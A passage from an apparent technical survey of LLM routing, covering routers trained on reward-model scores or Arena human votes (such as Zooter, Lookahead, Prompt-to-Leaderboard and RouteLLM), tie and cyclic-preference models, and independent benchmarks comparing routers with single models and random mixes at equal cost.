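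With all three reward models, the router had lower regret at a given cost than every policy that didn't use category labels. It also beat the category policy with two of the reward models, but with GRM-2B the category policy had slightly lower regret at one higher cost level. In some categories, GRM-2B gave most of its highest scores to a single language model, so there was little to gain from choosing a model for each prompt.

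A version of Zooter did about as well as the new router. Hasanaliyev and colleagues infer that Zooter works because expected rewards are predictable. A more exact explanation may be that both methods learn the differences between models' rewards, since Zooter's softmax also removes any amount common to all the scores.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the reward model with verified correctness. Four language models answered about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model's expected reward is then its chance of being right. If model A is right with probability p and model B with probability q, A alone is right with probability p(1 − q) and B alone with probability q(1 − p). The difference is p − q, so the model with the higher average always wins more often.

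The router beat Zooter and the other policies on these questions and nearly matched the policy that looked up each question's subject. This is useful because real prompts don't come with subject labels. However, the router may have learned little more than how to recognise the subject.

### When the same reward model trains and grades

Apart from the MMLU-Pro test, Hasanaliyev and colleagues evaluated their router only with the reward model they had used to train it. If a reward model overrates one language model, the router learns to send that model too many prompts, and the evaluation counts those choices as successes. Suppose people's votes imply a lead of 0.3 for model A on some prompt, and the reward model overrates model B by 0.5. The router picks B and has zero measured regret, although 57% of people would choose A.

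A reward model's scores can be easy to predict even when it is poor at choosing answers. The OpenAssistant reward model's scores were the most predictable of the three. But when Lu and colleagues used an OpenAssistant reward model, probably the same one, to choose among six finished answers, the answers it chose had a mean rank of 3.42. The six language models' ranks average 3.34, so choosing with this reward model was about as good as using an average model for every prompt. A router that predicted its scores perfectly would probably do no better.

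A reward model's scores may be easier to predict if its preferences are simple. For example, a model that mostly rewards length would have very predictable scores, because a prompt usually shows whether it needs a long answer.

The same difficulty affects later routers. In *BEST-Route*, Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2025) trained a router that can also request several answers from a cheap model. They collected 20 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from eight language models, including GPT-4o, and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. A smaller reward model, trained to reproduce ArmoRM's ranking, picks the best of the cheap model's answers.

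The router reads the prompt and predicts, for each cheap model and each number of answers, the chance that the best answer will score at least as high as one answer from GPT-4o. It then uses the cheapest combination whose chance is above a threshold set by the user, or GPT-4o if no combination qualifies. Because it predicts this chance instead of an average score, it would not overrate a model for a few brilliant answers.

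Ding and colleagues report that their method cut costs by 60% compared with always using GPT-4o, while the average ArmoRM score fell by 0.8%. With a simpler router, the score fell by 5.1% for the same saving.

People might notice a larger difference than this. When Gera and colleagues compared ArmoRM with human votes, its win rates for individual language models were typically off by about 9 percentage points. The comparison also favours the cheap models, because their answers were selected for a high score and so will include some that ArmoRM overrates, whereas GPT-4o's single answer was not selected. Ding and colleagues found that the ArmoRM score kept rising as the small reward model chose among more answers. They took this as a sign that the small model was not being exploited, but it only checks one reward model against another.

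The percentages are also hard to interpret. In the paper's one worked example of ArmoRM's judgments, two answers about having a fever score 0.112 and 0.127. The higher-scoring answer is longer and adds when to see a doctor. If GPT-4o's average score were 0.12, a fall of 0.8% would be about 0.001 points. Adding 1 to every score wouldn't change how any two answers compare, but it would shrink the percentage fall to less than 0.1%.

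Ding and colleagues also measured BLEU and ROUGE, two older metrics based on shared words. At the 60% saving, BLEU fell by 18% and ROUGE by 22%. The researchers caution that both metrics often agree poorly with human judgment, so the drops are not a reliable measure of how much quality was lost. But the simpler router did worse on these metrics too, which is some evidence that the ranking of the two routers does not depend on ArmoRM.

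*SWRouter* (2026), which chooses a model at each turn of a long conversation, likewise uses one judge model's scores for both training and evaluation. Training the router uses only which models scored higher than others on a prompt. Evaluation also considers how high the scores are, because every model may answer badly if the router gives the models too little of the conversation. The best model may then be easy to identify, but the user still gets a poor answer.

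### A different judge

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a more independent test in *Lookahead Routing for Large Language Models*, training a router on a reward model's scores and having GPT-4 judge the answers. The training scores for about 44,000 general prompts came from a later version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which had ranked the twenty PPE models so well. For another 15,500 prompts on math and code, they used checkable answers.

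The Lookahead router also learns about the answers themselves. In the stronger of its two versions, the input is the prompt followed by a block of 64 placeholders for each of five language models. During training, the router has to fill in missing words in each model's answer, with only a few missing at first and all of them later. In use, it computes its hidden state for the empty blocks in a single step, without generating any text, and a small classifier uses that state to choose a model.

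The table gives results on three tests that GPT-4 judged. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores are percentage win rates against an older GPT-4 model's answers, and MT-Bench scores are average grades out of 10.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | 29.4 | 32.4 | 7.70 |
| Best single model on each test | 37.6 | 44.1 | 7.99 |
| Zooter, retrained on the same data | 37.0 to 37.2 | 41.2 to 42.3 | 7.78 to 7.79 |
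| Lookahead | 40.0 | 44.3 | 8.09 |
| Reward model chooses among five written answers | 41.6 | 55.7 | 8.28 |
| Perfect choice for each prompt | 57.6 | 77.1 | 8.79 |

Lookahead beat the best single model on all three tests, but its lead on Arena-Hard was only 0.2 points, or one prompt in 500. Zooter did worse than the best single model every time. The best single model is a hard standard because it differs from test to test and a user would not know it in advance. Still, a router that cannot match it adds little for someone with one main kind of prompt.

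Training on answers raised Lookahead's average score by 6.8 points, to 40.8, across these three tests and four on math and code. On this scale, random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100.

Much of Lookahead's success came from recognising the type of task. On the two coding tests, it sent essentially every prompt to the one model that specialised in code, and it matched that model's scores. The reward model, which chose among five written programs, scored lower, with 83.5% against 87.2% on one test and 77.8% against 82.9% on the other.

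On Arena-Hard, by contrast, the reward model gained 11.6 points over the best single model by reading the answers, while the router gained almost nothing. Part of this gap is unavoidable. Suppose all five models have the same expected reward on a prompt, and the scores of single answers vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. A router then gets the same expected reward whichever model it picks, but the highest-scoring of five written answers will be 1.16 above that on average. No prediction made before the answers exist can capture that gain, so the score of a reward model that reads them is too high a target for a router.

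GPT-4's verdicts are better evidence than the training reward model's scores, but GPT-4 has biases too, and it may share some of the reward model's. None of these studies asked people to compare the answers their routers had chosen. *RouterWorld* (2026), which trains its routers on other data, gives an example of a small human check. Six experts labelled 150 answers from seven language models without seeing the LLM judge's verdicts. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the experts' majority and measured how often the experts agreed with each other.

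A direct test of a router trained on reward scores would not need many more human judgments. People would have to vote only on prompts for which the router chose a different model from the one it is being compared with, because otherwise both answers would come from the same model. About 400 decisive votes would give a margin of error of five percentage points.

A small number of reliable labels can also improve the training itself. *Meta-Router* (2025) combines cheap judgments from crowds or LLM judges with a smaller set of expert-verified ones. It treats the evaluation method like a treatment in a medical trial, estimates how much the cheap method changes the result for each kind of prompt, and corrects for that difference when training the router. For example, if an LLM judge overrates a wordy model on math but not on chat, the correction can lower the model's math scores without changing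 its chat scores.

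## Predicting the winner from the prompt and the models' names

A router trained on reward scores learns the reward model's preferences, including any bias toward one language model's style. Training on human votes avoids this. Each Arena vote records a prompt, the names of two models and the winner, so a forecaster can learn which models people prefer on which kinds of prompt without scoring any answers.

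A small experiment from early 2024 gives an idea of how much the prompt improves predictions based on the models' names. It used 33,000 Arena votes between 20 models, with a tenth kept for testing. On the 2,367 test votes that were not ties, always picking the model with the higher Bradley-Terry rating was right 74.1% of the time. A small neural network given only the models' names was right 75.0% of the time, and one also given the prompt was right 76.2% of the time.

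Reading the prompt therefore raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, or about 28 votes. Some of this gain may be luck, especially since there was no separate set of votes for tuning the network. The models also differed so much in quality that their names alone were enough to predict most votes. GPT-4, for example, won 85% of its decisive votes. Still, the predictions were sensible, with the models' predicted ratings close together for "hello, how are you?" and far apart for a difficult physics question.

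### A ranking for every prompt

Arena's overall ranking gives little information about how models perform on narrow tasks. SQL database queries make up only 0.6% of its prompts, and a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect 500,000 to 830,000 votes in all to rank models on SQL. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to produce a ranking from the prompt alone, a method they call P2L.

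They start with an ordinary chat model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a coefficient for every language model in the ranking. If θ_A(z) is model A's coefficient on prompt z, then

P(A beats B on prompt z) = σ(θ_A(z) − θ_B(z))

If the coefficients for a prompt are 1.2 for model A, 0.7 for model B and −0.3 for model C, A should win 62% of votes against B and 82% against C.

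Training uses the same penalty as a reward model, −log σ(θ_winner(z) − θ_loser(z)), with coefficients in place of scores. If the coefficients were the same for every prompt, the method would reduce to Arena's ordinary ranking.

Frick and colleagues trained versions of P2L with 135 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 1.5 million votes between 130 models. Those models form 8,385 possible pairs, so the average pair has at most 179 votes, spread over every subject people ask about. P2L can work with so few votes per pair because one network produces all the coefficients. A vote on one SQL prompt changes the predictions for similar prompts, and a vote between models A and B helps to predict how A will do against model C.

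### Ties and "both are bad"

To learn from ties and "both are bad" votes as well, Frick and colleagues extended the Rao-Kupper model of ties. Let φ_A be e raised to the power of A's coefficient, and let λ be a number of at least 1 that P2L also predicts from the prompt. Then

P(A wins) = φ_A / (φ_A + λφ_B + 1)

P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + φ_A + φ_B)

Swapping A and B in the first formula gives B's chance of winning, and the remaining probability is the chance of an ordinary tie. A larger λ makes ties more likely. The 1 in each formula stands for an imaginary bad model whose coefficient is always zero.

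The table shows two prompts with λ = 1.5. On both, φ_A is three times φ_B, so the gap between the coefficients is the same.

| Outcome | Easy prompt (φ_A = 6, φ_B = 2) | Hard prompt (φ_A = 1.2, φ_B = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 60% | 43% |
| B wins | 17% | 13% |
| Tie | 12% | 6% |
| Both are bad | 11% | 38% |

A plain Bradley-Terry model would make the same prediction for both prompts. The extended model also predicts that voters will often reject both answers to the hard prompt. Its coefficients therefore measure how good a model's answers are likely to be in absolute terms, which a reward model's scores do not. This measure depends on the voters' standards, though, and Arena's voters have become harsher over time.

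P2L's λ varies by prompt but is the same for every pair of models, so it does not solve the problem with ties that Ameli and colleagues found.

### Combining prompts

A company may want to know which model is best for its own customers. P2L can predict a ranking for each of their prompts, but averaging the coefficients can give the wrong overall order. Suppose A leads B by 4 on one prompt in five and trails by 0.6 on the rest. A's average lead is 0.32, yet its expected win rate is

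0.2 × σ(4) + 0.8 × σ(−0.6) = 0.48

As with expected rewards, a very large lead raises the average much more than it raises the win rate.

Frick and colleagues avoid this by averaging the predicted win probabilities for each pair of models over the prompts, then fitting one Bradley-Terry rating per model to the averages. The probabilities act as fractional votes, as in AutoEval, but P2L predicts them without any model generating an answer.

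"Prompt-to-Leaderboard" compared these combined rankings with rankings from human votes on Chinese prompts and on math prompts. With 100 to 250 prompts, P2L's predicted win rates matched the human votes almost as closely as the noise in those votes allowed. An ordinary ranking needs thousands of votes to become stable. However, Chinese and math are large categories on Arena, so this doesn't show that P2L would do as well on a specialised subject that Arena's voters rarely ask about.

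### Tests against votes

The first test used 41,507 held-out votes between 34 widely used models. Frick and colleagues compared P2L's average penalty with those of two simpler forecasters, one that used a single ranking for all prompts and one that gave every outcome the same chance. The single ranking had a lower penalty than equal chances, and the best version of P2L reduced the penalty further, by several times as much.

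A gain of this size is possible when models have different strengths. Suppose A beats B in 80% of votes on math and 20% of votes on creative writing, with equal numbers of votes on each. A single ranking rates the models as equal, so its average penalty is 0.69, no better than a coin flip. A forecaster that recognises the type of prompt has a penalty of 0.50. Part of P2L's gain could also come from predicting which prompts lead to ties or "both are bad" verdicts, if those count as outcomes. The penalty can't be converted directly into pairwise accuracy, so P2L's result is hard to compare with those for reward models.

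For nine days in January 2025, Arena's visitors also voted on P2L as a router. Four versions, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each sent every prompt to whichever of 34 models had the highest coefficient. The best single model, Gemini-exp-1206, had an Arena score of 1364. All four routers scored higher, and the one with 1.5 billion parameters came first on Arena with 1389.

A lead of 25 points means winning about 53.6% of votes. The lead was larger when routers and models were each scored on their weakest category, with the best router 51 points ahead of the best single model. P2L tended to send math prompts to OpenAI's o1 and creative ones to Gemini-exp-1206, so a weakness in one model affected its results less.

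Larger versions otherwise did better, and Frick and colleagues could not explain why the version with 1.5 billion parameters beat the one with 7 billion. It may have been luck, because the four routers shared 8,616 comparisons, or about 2,150 each, and chance would typically move a score from that many votes by 7 or 8 points. The highest of four scores also tends to be a little too high. Arena did not yet adjust its default ratings for style, so some of the routers' lead may come from choosing models whose style voters like on each kind of prompt.

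LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, was a harder test for a router trained only on preferences. The largest version of P2L scored 59.3, about the same as the best single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 59.2. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 58.4, and the smaller ones scored 54.9 to 57.0. Choosing models by predicted preference did little harm to correctness here, but it brought no clear gain over always using Claude.

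Arena has since released its own router, Max. *Introducing Max* (February 2026) reports that the router is powered by more than 5 million votes and ranked first overall, with a score of 1500. A version that also considers speed scored 1495 and began answering more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model.

Max's lead can be very small. In May 2026, Arena's *Multimodal Max* reported that on prompts with images, Max was 3 points ahead of the best single model, which means winning about 50.4% of votes. Max sent 62% of those prompts to one model, and sending the other 38% elsewhere gained 12 points, so the main model was evidently not the highest-rated one. Max may have favoured it for its speed. On the two image-editing leaderboards, Max came second to a slower model.

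### Compared with a reward model

P2L processes a prompt once to compare all the models in its training data, while a reward model needs every model's answer first. P2L also learns from votes on each model by name, so votes against a model lower its coefficient even if its style would get too high a score from a reward model.

P2L can't rate a model that is missing from its training votes, because it has no coefficient for that model. A reward model can score a new model's answers on the day it comes out, which is why AutoEval uses one. P2L can also go out of date if a company changes a model but keeps its name.

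P2L predicts how a model usually does on a prompt, so it can't allow for an unusually good or bad answer. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes on some prompt. Half of the time A writes a good answer, which wins 80% of votes, and half of the time it makes a mistake and wins only 40%. P2L can do no better than always pick A, with an accuracy of 60%. A forecaster that reads the answers and notices the mistakes picks A in the first case and B in the second, and is right 70% of the time:

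0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%

A reward model does this only if it recognises the mistakes. The advantage matters most when predicting single votes, because such variation averages out over many prompts.

### Choosing between a strong and a weak model

A router can avoid the problem of missing models by predicting only whether a prompt needs a strong model. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained several such routers on about 65,000 Arena votes between 64 models. Each pair of models had very few votes, so they grouped the models into ten tiers by Arena score. They treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak, then trained the routers to predict from the prompt whether the strong model would win. The router sends the prompt to the strong model if the predicted chance of a win is above a threshold. Raising the threshold saves money but lowers the quality of the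 answers.

One of their methods needs no training in advance. For each new prompt, it fits Bradley-Terry ratings for the two sides, giving votes on similar prompts up to about ten times the weight of votes on unrelated ones. Another, called matrix factorization, gives each model a list of numbers, multiplies it entry by entry with a list computed from the prompt, and uses a weighted sum of the products as the model's score.

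The main test was choosing between GPT-4 and the much cheaper Mixtral-8x7B. The table shows the share of prompts that had to go to GPT-4 to close half of the quality gap between the two models. Each entry for a trained router is the best result among the four methods.

| Test | Random choice | Trained on votes | Trained on votes and added labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (open-ended questions) | 49% | 25% | 13% |
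| MMLU (knowledge) | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 50% | 54% | 34% |

Training on votes alone helped on open-ended questions but did little or no better than chance on knowledge and math questions. Ong and colleagues attribute this to the difference between these exam questions and what people ask on Arena. Adding about 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data, clearly improved the MMLU result. For the other two tests, they added 120,000 verdicts from GPT-4. GPT-4 also graded the answers to MT-Bench, which has only 160 questions, so the 13% may be too optimistic.

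The routers also worked, without retraining, on models that were not in their training data. The best one closed 80% of the performance gap between Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus by sending 36% of prompts to Opus, while random routing had to send 72%. For two sizes of Llama 3.1, the figures were 29% and 76%. This makes sense if the routers had learned which prompts are difficult, since the same prompts are difficult for many models. But predicting difficulty would not help them choose between two equally strong models.

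### Budgets and cyclic preferences

P2L can also choose among many models with different prices. Frick and colleagues set the probability of using each model to maximise the router's win rate against a given mix of opponents while keeping the expected cost within a budget. Suppose an expensive model costs 10 units per prompt and wins 60% of votes against those opponents, while a cheap one costs 2 units and wins 45%. With a budget of 4 units per prompt, the router should use the expensive model a quarter of the time, which gives a win rate of about 49%.

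In this setup, the budget applies to each prompt separately. A router that could spend less on easy prompts and more on hard ones might do better for the same total cost.

Another possible aim is the highest Arena rating. Frick and colleagues prove that both aims lead to the same choice if the Bradley-Terry model holds for every prompt. Let q_a be the share of votes in which the router faces opponent a, and let R be its overall win rate. Its rating θ on that prompt is the number that satisfies

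sum over opponents of q_a × σ(θ − θ_a) = R

The left-hand side rises with θ, so a higher win rate always means a higher rating. P2L's coefficients give the win rates needed to calculate R, so the router can find the best choice without collecting votes on every pair.

The result depends on those coefficients giving the right win rates, which is impossible if preferences are cyclic. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, then A's coefficient would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that cycles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons.

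A cycle can also appear when every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three models the same coefficient, so it predicts that each model has a 50% chance of winning any comparison.

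The best choice now depends on the opponents. If the router faces A in 60% of votes and B and C in 20% each, and a model would draw level with itself, the actual win rates are:

| Router's choice | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A | 50% |
| B | 43% |
| C | 57% |

C is the best choice because it beats A. If the router mostly faced B, A would be best. P2L would rate the three models equally in either case.

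However, P2L can handle some cycles. If the three rankings belonged to math, code and chat prompts instead of three groups of voters, the votes would form a cycle overall but not within any subject. P2L would give each subject its own order and predict correctly. It can't do this for differences between voters, because its only input is the prompt.

Cycles do not seem to be a serious problem at the top of Arena's ranking. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) includes a table of pairwise preferences from an early set of Arena votes, in which GPT-4 beat every other selected model. However, the votes violated stricter conditions that the Bradley-Terry model implies. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C at least 70% of the time.

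*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a larger analysis of 1.8 million Arena votes, found that votes between versions of the same model were consistently more decisive than the models' ratings implied, by a factor of 1.37. If this factor applies to the logarithm of the odds, a predicted win rate of 55% would really be about 57%. The paper's explanation is that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting the error hardly changed the ranking, but it matters to a developer who wants to know how clearly a new version beats the old one.

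A forecaster can represent cycles by giving each answer a short list of numbers instead of one. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) does this and tests it on preferences arranged to form cycles. A similar list could in principle replace P2L's single coefficient for each model.

### Independent tests of routers

The live tests of P2L and Max ran on Arena and used routers trained on Arena's votes. Outside groups have mostly tested routers on questions with checkable answers, so their results show whether routing improves correctness.

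*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets. One set of tests used 20 small models of similar size, and the other used 13 leading models, including GPT-5. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Small models | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| Best single model | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% | 68.6% |
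| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Perfect choice for each question | 91.6% | 85.7% |

The best router beat the best single model by 3.9 points among small models and 2.6 points among leading ones. RouteLLM, choosing between GPT-5 and a cheaper Qwen model, also beat GPT-5 alone, scoring 67.7%. But several routers did worse than the best single model. The commercial router OpenRouter, which could choose GPT-5, averaged 49.7% on the nine datasets it could run, while GPT-5 alone averaged 65.6% on them.

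Even the best routers did slightly worse than using the best model for each dataset, and they had trained on other questions from the same datasets. Most of their gain could therefore come from recognising the type of question, as with the routers trained on reward scores.

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, found the same with 14 models and 294 questions. Lee ran every model on every question twice and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. The best single model failed on 29 questions that some other model could answer. Assigning one model to each type of task in advance fixed 21 of them. Using the version of this assignment that Lee adopted, the models answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, compared with 245 for $7.69 with the best single model.

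Running the models twice matters because choosing the best model in hindsight also benefits from luck, which no router can predict. In Lee's experiment, 5.4% of the results changed between the two runs.

Luck does not explain the whole gap, though. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models answer each question ten times and used each model's majority result. The score from always choosing the best model for each question fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, still far above the scores of the best routers.

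Their main experiment trained 21 routing methods, including P2L, to predict correct answers on five benchmarks. P2L averaged 76.5%, just behind Zooter's 77.0%. A much simpler method, which finds similar training questions and picks the model that did best on them, averaged 76.9%. The experiment tested P2L only partially, because it used general-purpose text encoders and correctness labels in place of a language model trained on votes. But more training data, larger encoders and full retraining together improved eight of the methods by only 1.2 points on average.

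Even the small advantage may disappear on unfamiliar kinds of questions. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model on questions unlike the routers' training data when cost didn't matter.

Routers can still be useful for saving money. In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 12 routers on 8,400 questions and compared each with the best model it could choose. Most had about the same accuracy and cost as that model, evidently because they chose it too often. Two cut costs by about 35% while losing less than 2% of the accuracy. RouteLLM ranked ninth on the main measure of accuracy and cost, but first for how often it picked the cheapest model that gave a correct answer. It ranked first partly because it had only two models to choose from.

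A fair test of cost savings again compares the router with random choice at the same cost. If a strong model is right 70% of the time at a cost of 10 per prompt and a weak one is right 50% of the time at a cost of 2, choosing between them at random with equal probability gives 60% accuracy at an average cost of 6. A router with the same average cost has to be right more than 60% of the time to improve on random choice.

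In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to six commercial routers in 14 settings. None beat a random mix of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at the same cost. The routers' accuracy was 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points lower, and the shortfall was too large to attribute to chance in 13 of the 14 settings. The exception was a router fitted to the researchers' own training questions.

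Routing is hard partly because a stronger model helps most on questions of medium difficulty. Wang and colleagues model the chance of a correct answer as σ(ability − difficulty). With abilities of 2 and 0, the stronger model's advantage is 46 percentage points at a difficulty of 1, but only 4 points at a difficulty of −3 or 5. Both models usually get the easiest questions right and the hardest ones wrong, so a router gains little by telling those two groups apart. Wang and colleagues' own router, which sends difficult questions to the stronger of two models, did no better than the random mix.
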